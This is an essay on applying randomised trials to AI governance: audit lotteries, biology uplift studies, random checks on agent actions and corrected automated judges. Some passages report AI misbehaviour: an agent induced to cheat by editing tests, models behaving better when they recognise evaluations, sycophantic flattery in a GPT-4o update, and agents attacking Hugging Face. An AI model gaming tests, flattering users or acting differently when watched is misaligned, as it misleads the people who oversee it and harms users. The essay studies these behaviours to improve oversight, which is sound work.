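Private facilities that had no licence at the start were 8.9 percentage points more likely to close in the inspected markets, and visits to public facilities rose by 19%. Patients paid no more on average and didn't seek care less often. But unlicensed facilities as a group treated about as many patients as before, because new ones opened and some of the closed ones reopened, often still without a licence. A trial that followed only the original facilities would have missed this. Restrictions on an AI system could have a similar result if its users switch to a competitor.

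We don't know whether the inspections made anyone healthier. Kenya's records of deaths are too incomplete to use (the World Health Organization estimated that 45% went unregistered in 2021), so Bedoya and colleagues assume that a better score leads to fewer infections and deaths. The largest gains were in buildings, equipment and supplies, which cost money, so they were probably more than superficial compliance. But a clinic can buy sterile needles and still give patients the wrong drug. The estimates are also less precise than if each facility had been assigned separately, because the lottery assigned whole markets and the 1,348 facilities were in only 273 of them.

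### Expecting an audit and getting one

Levine warned Congress that his California study doesn't measure deterrence, since the threat of an inspection may have made the uninspected workplaces safer too.

To separate the effect of expecting an audit from the effect of receiving one, a regulator can randomise the announced odds as well as the audits. Suppose it tells half of a large group of developers, chosen by lot, that they have a 10% chance of an audit, tells the rest that they have a 50% chance, and then draws the audits at those odds. These incident rates are invented:

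| Announced chance of an audit | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% |

Among developers that got no audit, the higher announced chance of an audit lowers the incident rate by 3 points, which is the deterrent effect. Among those that faced a 10% chance, getting the audit lowers the rate by 5 points, which is the direct effect. Both comparisons are fair because a lottery decided both the chance each developer faced and which developers were audited.

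OSHA's cutoffs provide a weaker test of deterrence. A site just above the cutoff for the main list had a chance of inspection 31 percentage points higher than a site just below it. Among sites that OSHA hadn't selected for inspection, Johnson and colleagues found that those just above a cutoff had as many injuries the next year as those just below it. They conclude that the threat of inspection had little effect. But OSHA never told sites that they were on the list, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year. Managers could hardly respond to a risk they didn't know about, so this is poor evidence about audits that a regulator announces. Even the most precise comparison has a standard error of about 3%, so a modest deterrent effect is still possible.

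In Gujarat, the plants that got extra inspections noticed them but didn't expect costly penalties any more often, and they cut their pollution very little. The auditors there reacted much more strongly to the prospect of a check. They knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being measured again, and false reports fell by about 80%. Their pay and independence changed at the same time, so the drop can't all be attributed to the threat of a check. But together the two trials suggest that an announced audit deters people only if they expect a bad result to have consequences for them.

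### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator could easily adopt several features of these trials. It could keep a list of the systems not selected in each lottery, which California's researchers didn't have. It could measure harm with data that doesn't come from the audited companies, and have a second auditor repeat a randomly chosen share of the tests. Repeating a test is easier for an AI system than for a plant's emissions, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the system the first auditor tested, while emissions change from week to week.

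The effect of AI audits on incidents would be much harder to measure. The federal workplaces that OSHA didn't draw had an average of 4.6 serious injuries a year. The 2023 analysis covers about 16,000 entries in the lottery, which together would have had well over 300,000 serious injuries in five years, yet the effect of the draw was only just distinguishable from chance. No AI regulator has thousands of similar companies to draw from, each with several serious incidents a year.

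The workplaces also changed slowly. A guard fitted to a machine after an inspection may still protect workers five years later, and several years of injury records were enough to identify the most dangerous sites. An AI developer may replace its model several times in five years, along with the safeguards the auditors checked, so few people would still be using an AI system by the time a regulator had comparable records for it.

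The extra inspections in Gujarat more than doubled citations, but average pollution barely changed. Without the independent survey of emissions, the inspections would have looked like a success. A regulator with so few AI incidents to count will be tempted to rely on similar measures, such as the number of faults audits find or how well companies score on a checklist.

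## Random assignment among users, conversations and agent actions

Measuring the effect of an inspection through OSHA's lottery required more than 13,000 workplaces and several years of injury records. A large AI provider could enter that many users in a trial in an afternoon. Its servers assign each user a version of the system, so nobody can refuse the assignment, and some outcomes, such as whether an agent finishes a task, appear within minutes. An agent may also take dozens of actions in one task, and its developer can randomise each of them.

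These trials can show what a model helps people do and whether a particular safeguard works.

### What a restriction would withhold

Restricting a model prevents misuse only if the model would have helped someone cause harm. Researchers can estimate that help by giving the model to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing how well the two halves do. People in AI policy call these trials human uplift studies.

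Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

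For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring tiny volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes, and measured RNA. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had made them.

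The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the organisers planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The models didn't visibly help novices finish, but with nine successes in total, the trial was unlikely to detect help even if there was some. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with the models runs from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group.

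Growing cells was easier, and 68.8% of the group with models managed it, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059, on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence that the models helped). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Random assignment gives this second comparison less protection against bias, despite the lower p-value, because people already knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending.

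Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with the data to give a range of plausible effects. They estimated that access to the AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the estimate is a best guess rather than a test. But the group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which makes a modest benefit more believable than none.

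A regulator can't directly use this result to judge a restriction, because the internet-only group had no AI model at all, whereas a safety classifier blocks only some answers from one provider's models. A user who gets a refusal can try a competitor. The trial therefore estimates how much help novices would lose if every provider withheld all answers, and they would probably lose less under a single provider's classifier. The trial also provides little evidence about skilled biologists, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong.

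### Why these trials are hard to interpret

The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a post by one of its organisers for METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. The organiser estimates that one leading set of biology test questions cost more, at $2.9 million, and says the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, not money.

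Speed is a bigger problem. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the newest model they had used was six months old.

The organiser proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using its results to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. This would work only for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a danger but can't take back a model that anyone can download.

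Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. The researchers didn't expect to publish three of these studies, for commercial or security reasons. Several of the difficulties the paper describes rarely arise in drug trials.

A provider can change a model during a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same. One interviewee noticed the same model starting to refuse more requests while the team was designing its study. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing product. Hong and colleagues accepted this and gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August 2025. *Principles and Guidelines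 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version instead. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they apply to a model that many people will soon have stopped using.

Participants assigned to work without AI may also use it anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked it on the laptops and phones they handed out, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasional use. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to cheating without penalty. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly used the models and got the full benefit, the trial would understate the benefit by a fifth, which in a study of dangerous skills would make the model look safer than it is.

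People also differ in how well they use AI, and they improve with practice. The guidelines recommend measuring this skill beforehand and randomising within skill groups, which makes the comparison fairer. This doesn't predict what novices will manage after two more years of practice, which developers often need to know before releasing a model. In the biology trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help show why an experiment failed. Heavier users of the models didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, but people chose how much to use them, so this comparison is subject to confounding.

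In safety work, I would be wary of the guideline that sets a p-value threshold of 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but a trial then needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of finding a real effect. When the question is whether a model helps people make weapons, missing a real effect could be far worse than a false alarm. The guidelines' creators acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials.

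### Checking an agent's actions at random

Once an AI agent is at work, its operator has to decide which actions to check. Checking everything is slow and expensive, and checking only the actions that look risky leads back to confounding. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, solve this by drawing lots repeatedly within a single task:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as cancelling a customer's order, and the software holds it back.
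2. The software records the proposal and everything visible so far, including earlier errors and checks.
3. It tosses a fair coin. Heads sends the proposal to a reviewer, who can approve it, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Tails lets it go ahead.
4. The agent carries on, and the software tosses again at its next proposal.
5. When the task ends, the software scores the result.

The quantity of interest is the difference a check makes to the final score, given everything recorded up to that point:

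effect of a check = E[score if checked − score if not checked | history so far]

The effect of checking an action depends on what happens later in the task. Suppose an agent takes two actions, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, and either mistake ruins the task. A check always catches and corrects a mistake. Without checks, the agent succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Checking only the first action raises this to 80%, a gain of 16 points. If a coin flip decides whether the second action is checked, that action is right 90% of the time, and checking the first raises the success rate from 72% to 90%, a gain of 18 points. Checking both actions raises it from 64% to 100%, a gain of 36 points, which is more than twice the gain from checking one alone.

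Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate three effects: that of one check when later checks stay random, that of one check with no later checks, and that of following a whole policy, such as checking every cancellation, compared with never checking. The experiment measures the first effect almost directly. The analyst compares tasks in which a cancellation was checked with tasks in which one wasn't, and uses predictions of the score to reduce noise. Because the probability of each check is known, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

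The other two effects are harder to estimate because few tasks follow the policy of interest by chance. An agent that makes ten proposals has a 1-in-1,024 chance of getting no checks. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of a check varies with the type of action, earlier errors and similar facts, and use the model to subtract the effects of later checks. The estimates are reliable only if this model is roughly right.

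A test of the method used a simulated shop where an agent handles customers' orders, with 2,280 runs for each of two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, was the reviewer. For GPT-5 nano, checks raised the success rate both when the agent was looking up information and when it was changing records. Checks on cancellations and item changes helped, but the estimate for payment changes was too uncertain to show whether checks helped there. For Claude Haiku 5.5, checks on lookups made almost no difference on average, but checks on requests for a customer's account details helped.

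To test their modelling assumptions, the researchers ran each of nine checking policies 456 times with GPT-5 nano. Every policy led to an improvement in both their model's estimates and the actual runs, and the actual result fell within the estimated 95% interval for eight of the nine. This is good evidence that researchers can use one set of randomised runs to compare many policies, at least in a simple setting.

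In another test, the agents used a simulated phone. Checking GPT-5 nano's work with dates, times and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points out of 100 (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, checking one tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But Sawarni and colleagues reported on 49 groups of actions, and two or three of their intervals would exclude zero by chance even if checks did nothing. They recommend confirming findings like the timestamp result in a new trial.

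### Finding when an agent is easiest to corrupt

The same design can test attacks. Sawarni and colleagues gave coding problems to another small model, Qwen3.5 Flash, and told it not to edit the tests that checked its code. Half of the problem versions had contradictory tests, so no honest solution could pass. After each of the first five failed attempts, they sent the agent either a neutral note or one encouraging it to cheat, chosen at random with equal probability. The table shows how much the bad advice raised the chance that the agent eventually broke the rules.

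| When the agent got the note | Rise in rule-breaking (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| When fewer than half of the tests passed | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| When at least 80% passed, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The agent seems easier to corrupt when it is close to succeeding. It may also become easier to corrupt as it runs out of attempts, but the evidence for this is weaker because the first two intervals overlap a good deal. A developer could use results like these to decide when to watch an agent most closely, and could collect them without putting anyone outside the laboratory at risk.

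None of these experiments tested human reviewers or the most capable agents. In the shop and phone tests, the reviewer could replace a bad action with a better one, so part of the benefit may come from letting a stronger model do some of the work. The method also assumes that one run doesn't affect another. That assumption would fail for agents like those in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which could share what they had learned with each other.

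Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause, as described earlier, can answer similar questions more directly when a laboratory can copy the whole situation. Random checks are more practical during a real conversation, because the customer can't be copied.

### When the automated judge is wrong

A trial with thousands of runs needs a cheap way to score them, and developers often use another AI model as the judge. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, explain how this can produce seriously wrong scores, citing an earlier analysis, which they didn't repeat, of three automated judges scoring agents that use websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that works well but slowly would therefore score too low, and no single correction for the judge's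 errors would be right for both fast and slow agents.

Their remedy is to have people grade a random share of the runs, with known odds, and use those grades to correct the judge. Ameur and colleagues write the formula for successes. It works the same way for failures:

failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)]

For run i, mᵢ is a prediction of failure based on the judge's verdict and other records. Yᵢ is 1 if a person grading the run would find that it failed and 0 otherwise. Rᵢ is 1 if a person grades the run and 0 otherwise, and φᵢ is the probability that Rᵢ is 1.

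Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 runs and fails 200, giving a reported failure rate of 20%. But 160 of the passed runs were failures and 40 of the failed runs were successes, so the true rate is 32%. People grade a random 10% of the passed runs and 50% of the failed ones, 180 in all. On average they find 16 missed failures, each standing for ten, and 20 wrongly failed runs, each standing for two. The corrected count is then 200 + 160 − 40 = 320, which equals the true number of failures.

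The estimate from a single draw won't be exactly 320, and in this example it would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. But over many draws the errors average out to zero, however bad the judge is. This is because Rᵢ/φᵢ averages one, so each term averages mᵢ + Yᵢ − mᵢ, which is Yᵢ. The result requires that the lottery follows the stated odds, that nobody uses a run's own grade to make its prediction, and that the human graders are right.

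Ameur and colleagues compared the methods on partly simulated data for four agents. Correcting the judge with one fixed pair of error rates gave estimates that were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random human grading, the average error stayed below 0.3 points. They also simulated a team checking the results as grades came in, after each of 3,000 runs. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check only 53.5% of the time. Wider intervals designed for repeated checking did so 99.5% of the time.

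This samples finished runs at random, so it measures how often agents fail but not whether grading prevents failures. To measure prevention, a developer would need to randomise during the run, as Sawarni and colleagues did.

Randomly assigning checks and randomly selecting runs to grade by hand would work well together. Suppose checking an agent's actions raises its true success rate from 60% to 70% but makes its runs much longer, and the judge passes 85% of successes in short runs but only 40% in long ones. If the judge never passes a failure, the measured success rate will be 51% without checks and 28% with them. The checks would appear to lower the success rate, even though they were assigned at random. Grading a random share of both groups by hand would correct the error.

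### A successful test of the wrong thing

Providers also run live experiments on their users, usually called A/B tests, in which a random group gets a new version of a product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote the following month that the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

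Users probably did like the version that agreed too much. People enjoy agreement, so such a version can do well on ratings and repeat visits. Random assignment made the comparison between versions fair, but short-term approval was still a poor measure of whether the model was good for people. A user who is wrongly encouraged to quit a job or stop a medicine may rate the conversation highly and regret it months later.

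A larger test of the same kind would only have measured the users' approval more precisely. OpenAI needed to measure a different outcome, such as how often the model endorsed a plan that an independent expert would call harmful. Similarly, the trial guidelines ask researchers to decide beforehand which harms to look for and to measure them the same way in both groups. Their examples include over-reliance on AI and loss of skill, which may appear only after long use.

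To measure harms that develop slowly, a provider could keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months. But providers replace their models so often that the comparison may end before the harm appears.

### Withholding a safeguard from random accounts

The most direct way to test a safeguard on users would be to switch it off for a random group of accounts and compare the harm from those accounts with the harm from the rest. There is no well-known published example of a provider doing this, though companies may have done so privately, since they regularly test other features this way and have little reason to announce that they left some users unprotected.

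If a provider withheld a safeguard from 1% of accounts at random, an attacker who opened 100 accounts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one without it. The provider could assign the safeguard by person or payment card instead, but determined criminals can get round that too. This risk, together with the lack of consent from potential victims, makes withholding a safeguard against serious misuse a bad idea even for a few accounts.

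A provider could randomise more safely when it introduces a new safeguard, because no one would lose existing protection. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues points out that companies often release products in stages anyway, because they can't give them to everyone at once. Software could choose at random which accounts got the new safeguard in the first week and which in the fourth. The provider could then compare the two groups fairly for three weeks.

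The provider would also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the safeguard. A filter that blocks and records dangerous requests will make the group assigned to it look worse, just as inspections led factories to record more injuries. The provider could avoid this by having people grade a random share of conversations from both groups, but only for harm visible in the conversation.

Even a trial with millions of accounts is too small to reliably detect a safeguard's effect on the rarest harms. If one account in 10,000 is used for serious misuse during the trial and the safeguard halves that rate, the provider needs about 470,000 accounts in each group to detect the difference reliably. If the rate is one in 10 million, it needs about 470 million in each group.

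## Random assignment among AI companies and model releases

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and each releases a few a year, so a trial that randomises audits or release restrictions across companies or models would have a very small sample. By contrast, a provider can test a safeguard on millions of accounts.

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) compare the usual ways of checking AI and conclude that only pilot tests and randomised trials can show cause and effect, while benchmarks, attack exercises, impact assessments and audits cannot. They urge US agencies to run trials of high-stakes AI tools. In one such trial, officials in Colorado tested a tool that helps staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Reviewers liked it, and results looked better than in the past, but the trial did not find that it saved time compared with a control group.

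Ho and colleagues want trials of AI systems, not of audits, but people could make the mistake in their Colorado example with audits too. A company's satisfaction with its auditors, or a drop in incidents in the year after its first audit, is the same kind of evidence that misled people about the Colorado tool.

### How many releases a trial needs

The standard formula for the size of each group is

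n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₀² + σ₁²) / δ²

Here δ is the effect the trial should detect, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of the outcome without and with an audit. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of size δ, at 80%. If the outcome is whether a release has a serious incident, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of such an incident.

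In the earlier example, audits lower the incident rate from 25% to 18.75%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1523)/0.0625², or about 680 releases in each group. If audits lowered the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the trial would need about 4,700 releases in each group, even though the audits would prevent half of the incidents.

Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week biology trial in the summer of 2025, which is a pace of about 26 a year. At that pace, the first trial would take 52 years and the second about 360. Even if audits prevented every incident, a trial with a 25% incident rate would need about 24 releases in each group, or nearly two years' worth. (The formula is rough for groups this small.)

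Counting the incidents after each release gives more information than recording only whether there was one. Suppose unaudited releases average 20 minor incidents and audited ones average 15. If only chance made the counts vary, 11 releases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But some models have far more users than others, or can do far more damage. If the expected count typically differs by 80% from one release to the next, each group needs about 137 releases, which takes more than ten years.

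Good records can reduce the number of releases needed. If the number of users and similar facts explained three-quarters of the variance between releases, 42 releases in each group would be enough. The trial would still take a little over three years, by which time the first models in it would be obsolete.

A regulator could test a release restriction in a similar way. It might require 30 days of outside testing before every release and toss a coin to decide whether to add another 30. After a year, with 13 releases in each group and no adjustment for the differences between them, the trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the extra month prevented about two-thirds of later incidents, which is unlikely.

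### Audits that change more than one release

The formula assumes that each release is a separate case, but an audit may change a whole company. If an auditor finds that one agent stores passwords carelessly, the company will probably fix the fault in all its agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as a whole, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how staff make decisions, and a model can do harm without being released to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test, so a count of incidents per release might not have included the attack.

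The regulator could draw lots among companies instead. But releases from the same company resemble each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten releases from ten companies. The required number of releases grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of releases per company and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten releases each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The trial that needed 680 releases in each group now needs about 1,900, from 190 companies.

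Only six companies signed the main US agreement on AI audits. If a trial randomly chose three of them to be audited, there would be 20 possible assignments. Even if all three audited companies did better than all three others, the two-sided p-value would be 10%, so the trial could not reach the usual 5% significance level however large the effect was.

Companies also copy each other, which shrinks the measured benefit of an audit. If rivals gain half the benefit, the rate for unaudited releases falls from 25% to 21.9%. The difference between the groups is then 3.1 points instead of 6.25, and detecting it takes about 2,600 releases in each group. The measured benefit also shrinks if companies improve because they expect an audit.

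The bias can also go the other way. If a company moves its best safety engineers to the release under audit, its other releases may get worse, and the audit will look more useful than it is.

A regulator could measure how far fixes spread from checked safeguards to unchecked ones instead of trying to prevent the spread. It might have auditors check 20% of a company's safeguards in some periods and 80% in others, choosing both the periods and the safeguards at random. If the unchecked safeguards do better in the 80% periods than in the 20% periods, the improvements are probably spreading. But fixes from an 80% period will last into the next 20% period, so the analyst has to account for the order of the periods.

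### Incidents that only an audited company notices

Like workplace inspections, audits may lead companies to report more of their problems. Suppose audits cut the true incident rate from 25% to 18.75%, but unaudited companies report 50% of their incidents and audited companies report 70%. The reported rates would be 12.5% without audits and 13.1% with them. In this example, audits would look harmful whenever they raised the chance of reporting an incident by more than a third.

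Legal action can distort incident counts in the same way. When California sued OpenAI in late 2026, the state's attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is not comparable with the count at a company that no prosecutor has investigated.

Researchers need to look equally hard for harm in both groups. An outside team could run identical tests on audited and unaudited systems without knowing which were which, or count harm through reports from victims. Follow-up also has to last long enough. If an audited company discovers a break-in after three months and an unaudited one takes a year to discover one, a six-month trial will record only the first.

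### What to count when disasters are too rare

Catastrophes will always be too rare to compare in a trial of frontier releases. Researchers can only count more common problems that people believe lead to catastrophes, such as faults in a safeguard, slow repairs or failures on a hidden test. Reducing these problems may or may not reduce harm.

A rise in the number of faults found could mean that auditors are searching better or that the company is building worse software. The number of faults left unfound is more useful, and two auditors working separately can help estimate it. Suppose one finds 30 faults and the other finds 20, including 12 that the first also found. The second auditor found 12 of the first auditor's 30 faults, or 40%. If the second auditor found 40% of all faults, there are 50 in total. The two auditors have found 38 different faults, so about 12 remain. But the estimate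 will be too low if some faults, quite possibly the most dangerous ones, are hard for anyone to spot, because both auditors will miss them.

Average repair time can fall while the worst faults stay open longer. For example, a company with 90 minor faults and 10 serious ones might at first take 30 days to repair each fault. Under pressure from an auditor, it might start fixing each minor fault in 8 days but take 50 days to fix each serious one. Its average would fall to about 12 days, but the public would be in more danger.

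Results on hidden tests are more closely related to harm, but how closely depends on the threat. Suppose an audit leads a company to improve a filter, so that 10% of dangerous requests get past it instead of 20%. This halves the risk from a user who makes one such request by accident. But a criminal who can make 50 independent attempts will still get through at least once 99.5% of the time, so the trial would show a large improvement in the filter even though the criminal's chance of success had barely changed.

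A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. If audited companies train their models on more safety tests, those models may become better at spotting tests, and the hidden test would then overstate the audits' benefit. Testers should make the hidden test resemble ordinary work as closely as possible, and compare the results with a random sample of what the model does in real use.

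### Audits and government tests in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Those meetings are good for safety, but they will also spread the effects of any audit to a trial's comparison companies.

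At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees aim to meet by the end of January 2027. Because the companies share a deadline, no group will be left waiting for an auditor, so researchers can't compare early starters with late ones. Researchers could still randomise how the auditors work.

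Two of the six also let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic's work.

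OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four assessors that the company took on in November. Apollo Research has six people there for four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. According to ITPro, Goodfire analyses models during training, Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and METR examines alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). Each assessor gets the access its task needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors good choices but argues the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access.

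Comparing Anthropic's incidents with OpenAI's would not reliably show whether fuller access makes a company safer, because there are only two companies and they have different models, evaluators and problems. Sending METR to OpenAI's largest training run also makes it harder to judge METR's effect, because that run was probably riskier than the others to begin with.

State laws could eventually bring in more companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how California's SB 53 relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, its drafters removed a provision letting the attorney general make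 rules, and the Department of Technology will make recommendations to the legislature instead. A mandatory lottery among companies would therefore probably need a new law.

Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. If the law leaves the dates open, the state could randomly assign the month of each company's first audit. Californian lawmakers have worked on plans for independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors, from which auditors could be drawn at random.

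The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Act allows this mainly when information is missing or to investigate possible systemic risks, so choosing models purely by lot might be unlawful. Once the Commission has a reason to evaluate a model, it could draw lots with less legal risk to decide which experts evaluate it or which tests they run first.

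US government testing of AI models before release is voluntary. Trump ordered a system for it in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House discussed the rules with leading companies in August but kept them private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Government testers could check every model for the same basic dangers, then draw lots to decide which danger gets an extra week of testing. Outsiders could not trust the draw if the rules stayed secret. The testers would need to publish a numbered list of the dangers beforehand and take the random numbers from a public source, such as a state lottery.

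### What a lottery could decide without exempting anyone

All of these arrangements leave some choices open, and a lottery could make those choices without sparing any company its audit.

| The lottery decides | What every company still gets | What the comparison could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts first | The full audit, within the year | The effect of an earlier audit | Lasts only until the others catch up |
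| Which auditor does the work | A qualified auditor | Whether stricter auditors lead to safer systems | Few auditors have the skills |
| How deep the audit goes | The basic audit | The benefit of extra depth | Deep audits may change the whole company |
| How much notice the company gets | The same checks | How much companies tidy up beforehand | Does not directly measure harm |
| Which safeguards get extra checks | A basic check of every safeguard | The effect on those safeguards | Fixes spread to the others |
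| When evaluators watch most closely | Ordinary monitoring throughout | The short-term effect of closer attention | Improvements outlast the period |

Randomly choosing when each company must start complying suits a new legal duty, but it requires more than six companies. A trial with 12 companies, six in each group, could reach statistical significance, but it would detect only effects more than 1.5 times as large as the typical difference between companies.

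Assigning auditors by lot, as the Gujarat trial did, also stops companies from shopping for a lenient one. Because auditors differ in strictness, it would produce evidence about the effect of the repairs they order. Suppose a strict auditor orders repairs to 60% of the safeguards it examines and a lenient one orders repairs to 30%. If 20% of the strict auditor's safeguards later fail a hidden test, compared with 26% of the lenient auditor's, the repairs that depended on the choice of auditor lowered the failure rate by 6/0.3, or 20 percentage points. This assumes that auditors affect safety only through the repairs they order, but a strict auditor may also give better advice. The lottery could include only auditors qualified for the task, since a firm that specialises in reading a model's internal workings can't simply replace one that tests for biological threats.

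Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how deep an audit goes. At the first level, the highest that current practice reaches, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The second level requires more private information and a broader look at the company. Nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth. A regulator could give every company a first-level audit and randomly choose which ones also get a second-level audit. But a second-level audit covers the whole company, so the trial would again have too few companies.

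Alternating periods let researchers run a trial inside one company. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI spans about 17 weeks. Suppose that evaluators in a similar pilot tossed a coin each week to decide whether to read agents' records the same day or at the end of the month, with automatic alarms running throughout. If the weekly rate of unauthorised actions typically varied by 30% around its average, the evaluators could detect a fall of roughly 40%. A two-year trial with weekly tosses could detect a fall of about 16%. Both trials would miss the most valuable kind of improvement, a permanent repair, because a repair made in one week would also help in the next.

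### A trial of deeper checks on individual safeguards

The choice of which safeguards get extra checks is probably the best one to randomise, because a company has many more safeguards than releases. Suppose the six signatories of the accord each list 40 safeguards, such as the permission check on an agent that handles payments. That makes 240 cases. The trial could work as follows:

1. The auditors set aside any safeguard whose failure could lead to a catastrophe. These all get a deep check and stay out of the trial, and the company lists others to bring its total back to 40.
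2. Every safeguard in the trial gets the ordinary audit. A public draw selects half of each company's safeguards, balanced by risk, for a deep check as well. An auditor reads the source code and spends five days trying to get past the safeguard, and the company has 60 days to fix what the auditor finds.
3. The auditors report any dangerous fault to the company immediately, whichever group the safeguard is in.
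4. After 90 days, a second team that doesn't know the result of the draw spends one day attacking each safeguard, using the same methods for all of them. The outcome is whether the team gets through.
5. An analyst compares the failure rates of the two groups within each company and averages the differences. Every safeguard stays in the group that the draw gave it, even if the company blocked the deep check.

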